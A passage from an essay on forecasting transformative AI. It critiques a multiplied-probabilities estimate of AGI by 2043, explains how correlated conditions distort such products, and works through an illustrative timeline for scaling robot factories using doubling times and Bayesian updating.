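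| War does not derail it | 70% | China has not invaded Taiwan |
| A pandemic does not derail it | 90% | None has |
| A depression does not derail it | 95% | None has |

The product is

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

or 0.4 per cent. The last five conditions, which concern interruptions, matter less than one might expect. If all five were certain, the answer would still be only 1.1 per cent.

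The cost condition lowers the scenario's likelihood the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, which would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour on 2023 chips. Costs would have to fall by a factor of about 100,000. They expected better hardware to cut costs by a factor of no more than about 100, so more efficient software would have to provide the rest.

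Judging by today's models, useful work takes far less computing than that. Developers rarely publish the size of their models, but one that uses a trillion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) performs about two trillion operations for each token, or piece of a word. At 100 tokens a second, that is 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 1/500,000 of the lower estimate for the brain. In late 2025 Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens of output for one of its strongest models, so an hour of writing at that speed cost $9, plus the charge for whatever the model read. So 16 per cent now looks too low, at least for office work. These models can't do everything a person can, though, and the missing abilities may need much more computing.

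Developers have also partly met the condition about learning. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that people acquire most skills through years of trial and error, and that an AI cook can't bake a hundred soufflés in sequence any faster than a human cook. They thought developers would probably not find a way round this in time. Developers have since found one for mathematics and programming, by letting models attempt huge numbers of exercises that a computer marks. They still need one for tasks like baking soufflés.

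Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also used two occupations as evidence. Driverless cars had cost about $100 billion by 2023 without affecting the market for taxi drivers, and investors were giving up. Waymo's growth since then has made that evidence much weaker, although they said that commercial success within the decade would not surprise them. Their other example, radiology, has held up better. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2023 American regulators had approved about 200 radiology algorithms, yet hospitals were short of radiologists. Part of the job is explaining the findings to other doctors, and every hospital keeps its data differently.

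Treating the first three conditions as certain would raise the product from 0.4 per cent to about 10 per cent. More cautious values of 80, 80 and 60 per cent would give 4 per cent. Most of the news since 2023 has been about those three conditions, so anyone who accepts the framework should have raised the estimate perhaps tenfold and now be arguing mainly about robots, factories and politics.

### Conditions that succeed or fail together

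Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's conditions works only if each probability is estimated given that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose a scenario has five conditions, each with an 80 per cent chance. If they are independent, all five hold with probability 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. If one underlying cause decides them all, that probability is 80 per cent. If each can fail only when the other four hold, the five 20 per cent chances of failure add up to 100 per cent, so one always fails and the scenario never happens. The same five numbers are therefore consistent with any probability from 0 to 80 per cent.

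Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this trap and say they avoided it. They assumed that in a world on its way to AGI, companies would build chip factories much faster than today, while war and regulation would become more likely. That is the right way to reason, and it made their estimate for chips and power, 46 per cent, higher than it would otherwise have been. But it is hard to reason this way consistently ten times in a row.

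The conditions on running cost and on chip production show why. Both depend on how much computing an AGI needs. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that it needs little, in which case each condition has a 90 per cent chance of holding, and an 80 per cent chance that it needs a lot, in which case each has a 5 per cent chance. Taken alone, each condition then holds with probability

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22 per cent

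Multiplying 22 per cent by itself gives about 5 per cent. But the true chance that both hold is

0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.05² ≈ 16 per cent

which is more than three times as high. Once we know that running an AGI is cheap, it probably needs little computing, so the chance that chipmakers can meet the demand rises from 22 to about 75 per cent. A forecaster who enters 22 per cent for the second condition has counted the same bad luck twice.

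A list of conditions also treats every obstacle as a pass or a fail. Most obstacles in the historical cases caused delay first, and only some of the delays became permanent. A two-year delay makes a scenario miss a near deadline but hardly matters for a distant one. It is often better to estimate delays in years and then work out the date.

### From constraints to a date

The following procedure combines the two approaches.

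1. Name the rung. "A robot can assemble a robot" is a forecast of demonstration, and "robots do most factory work" is a forecast of adoption.
2. List the constraints between today and that rung, and note who controls each one. A company can choose what to spend, but it can't choose how long the grid operator takes.
3. Give each constraint a delay, taken from similar cases in the past. Estimate separately the chance that the project never finishes.
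4. Decide which delays overlap. If two tasks can run side by side, only the longer one counts, and if one must wait for the other, add them.
5. Ask which delays AI itself could shorten, and by what means.
6. Write down in advance which events would change the numbers.

In a scenario where AI-run factories expand rapidly, one question is when they will make 10 million general-purpose robots a year. At $20,000 each, those robots would cost buyers $200 billion a year, less than a tenth of what people spend on new cars. Demand therefore need not be the obstacle if the robots are useful. The inputs below are illustrative.

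Suppose AI that can run a factory is three years away. Choosing a site, getting permits, connecting the power and constructing the first factory take four years, but a company can start this work while it waits for the AI. Getting the factory to work then takes another two years. Tesla, for example, planned to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017 but reached that rate six months late, after removing some of its robots and adding workers. Elon Musk called the excessive automation a mistake.

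The first factory makes 50,000 robots a year. Reaching 10 million takes a 200-fold increase, or 7.6 doublings. If each doubling takes two years, the total is

max(3, 4) + 2 + 7.6 × 2 ≈ 21 years

where "max" means the larger of the two numbers. Counting from December 2026, the date is 2048. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | New date |
|---|---|
| Capable AI arrives in one year instead of three | 2048 (no change) |
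| Capable AI arrives in seven years | 2051 |
| The first factory is ready to start up in two years instead of four | 2047 |
| Making the first factory work takes four years instead of two | 2050 |
| Regulators halt all production for a year after an accident | 2049 |
| The first factory makes 500,000 robots a year | 2041 |
| Output doubles every year | 2040 |
| Output doubles every three years | 2055 |

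The doubling time affects the date most, because any delay in it is repeated over 7.6 doublings, while the other delays occur only once. The arrival time of capable AI, which people argue about most, hardly matters here. If it arrived two years earlier, the date wouldn't change, because the factory wouldn't be ready. The same bottleneck effect limits the gain from speeding up one step of any process.

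Judging by past growth, Epoch AI's doubling time of about three years looks too short for industrial robots. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories installed about 221,000 of them in 2014 and 542,000 in 2024, a doubling time of nearly eight years, and installations hardly grew after 2021. At that pace the scenario would not reach 10 million robots a year until the 2090s. Annual solar installations doubled about every two years between 2005 and 2015, and more slowly after that. Doubling every year has precedents mostly in emergencies. American factories made about 19,000 military aircraft in 1941, 48,000 in 1942 and 86,000 in 1943, but only 96,000 in 1944. That is roughly two doublings, paid for by the government, and this scenario needs more than seven in a row. On a feasibility space, doubling every two or three years would be in the zone with few precedents, and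 doubling every year for more than seven years would be in the zone with none.

The doubling time is the number that AI is most likely to change. If robots build the next factory, the supply of skilled workers no longer limits growth, which has no precedent. But robots would shorten only some of the steps. The power supply and the production of gears, motors and machine tools would also have to double, and each new site would need a permit. A forecaster who expects annual doubling should be able to explain how power, production and permitting would each keep up.

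To turn the dates into probabilities, suppose a forecaster expects AI to speed up robot production considerably, and gives a 25 per cent chance to doubling every year, 50 per cent to doubling every two years and 25 per cent to doubling every three years. Only annual doubling reaches the target by 2043, so the chance of meeting that deadline is 25 per cent. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that the expansion stops for good, because buyers lose interest or governments forbid it, the chance of meeting the deadline falls to 20 per cent.

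Suppose that the first factory is running and output doubles in its first year of expansion. The forecaster had given this a probability of 60 per cent if the true doubling time was one year, 25 per cent if it was two, and 15 per cent if it was three. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the doubling time is one year rises from 25 to 48 per cent. A second such year would raise it to 71 per cent if the two years were independent evidence. But a single government subsidy could have caused both, in which case the second year should count for much less.

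Other useful signs would appear before the first factory opens. Large orders for precision gears and machine tools would suggest that suppliers expect rapid growth. A fall in the hours of human work per robot would be better evidence than a rise in output, because a company can also raise output by hiring people. For institutional constraints, many places publish grid connection waiting times, as well as orders that take a whole fleet of machines out of service. If waiting times lengthened while robot demonstrations kept improving, the forecaster should forecast a later date.
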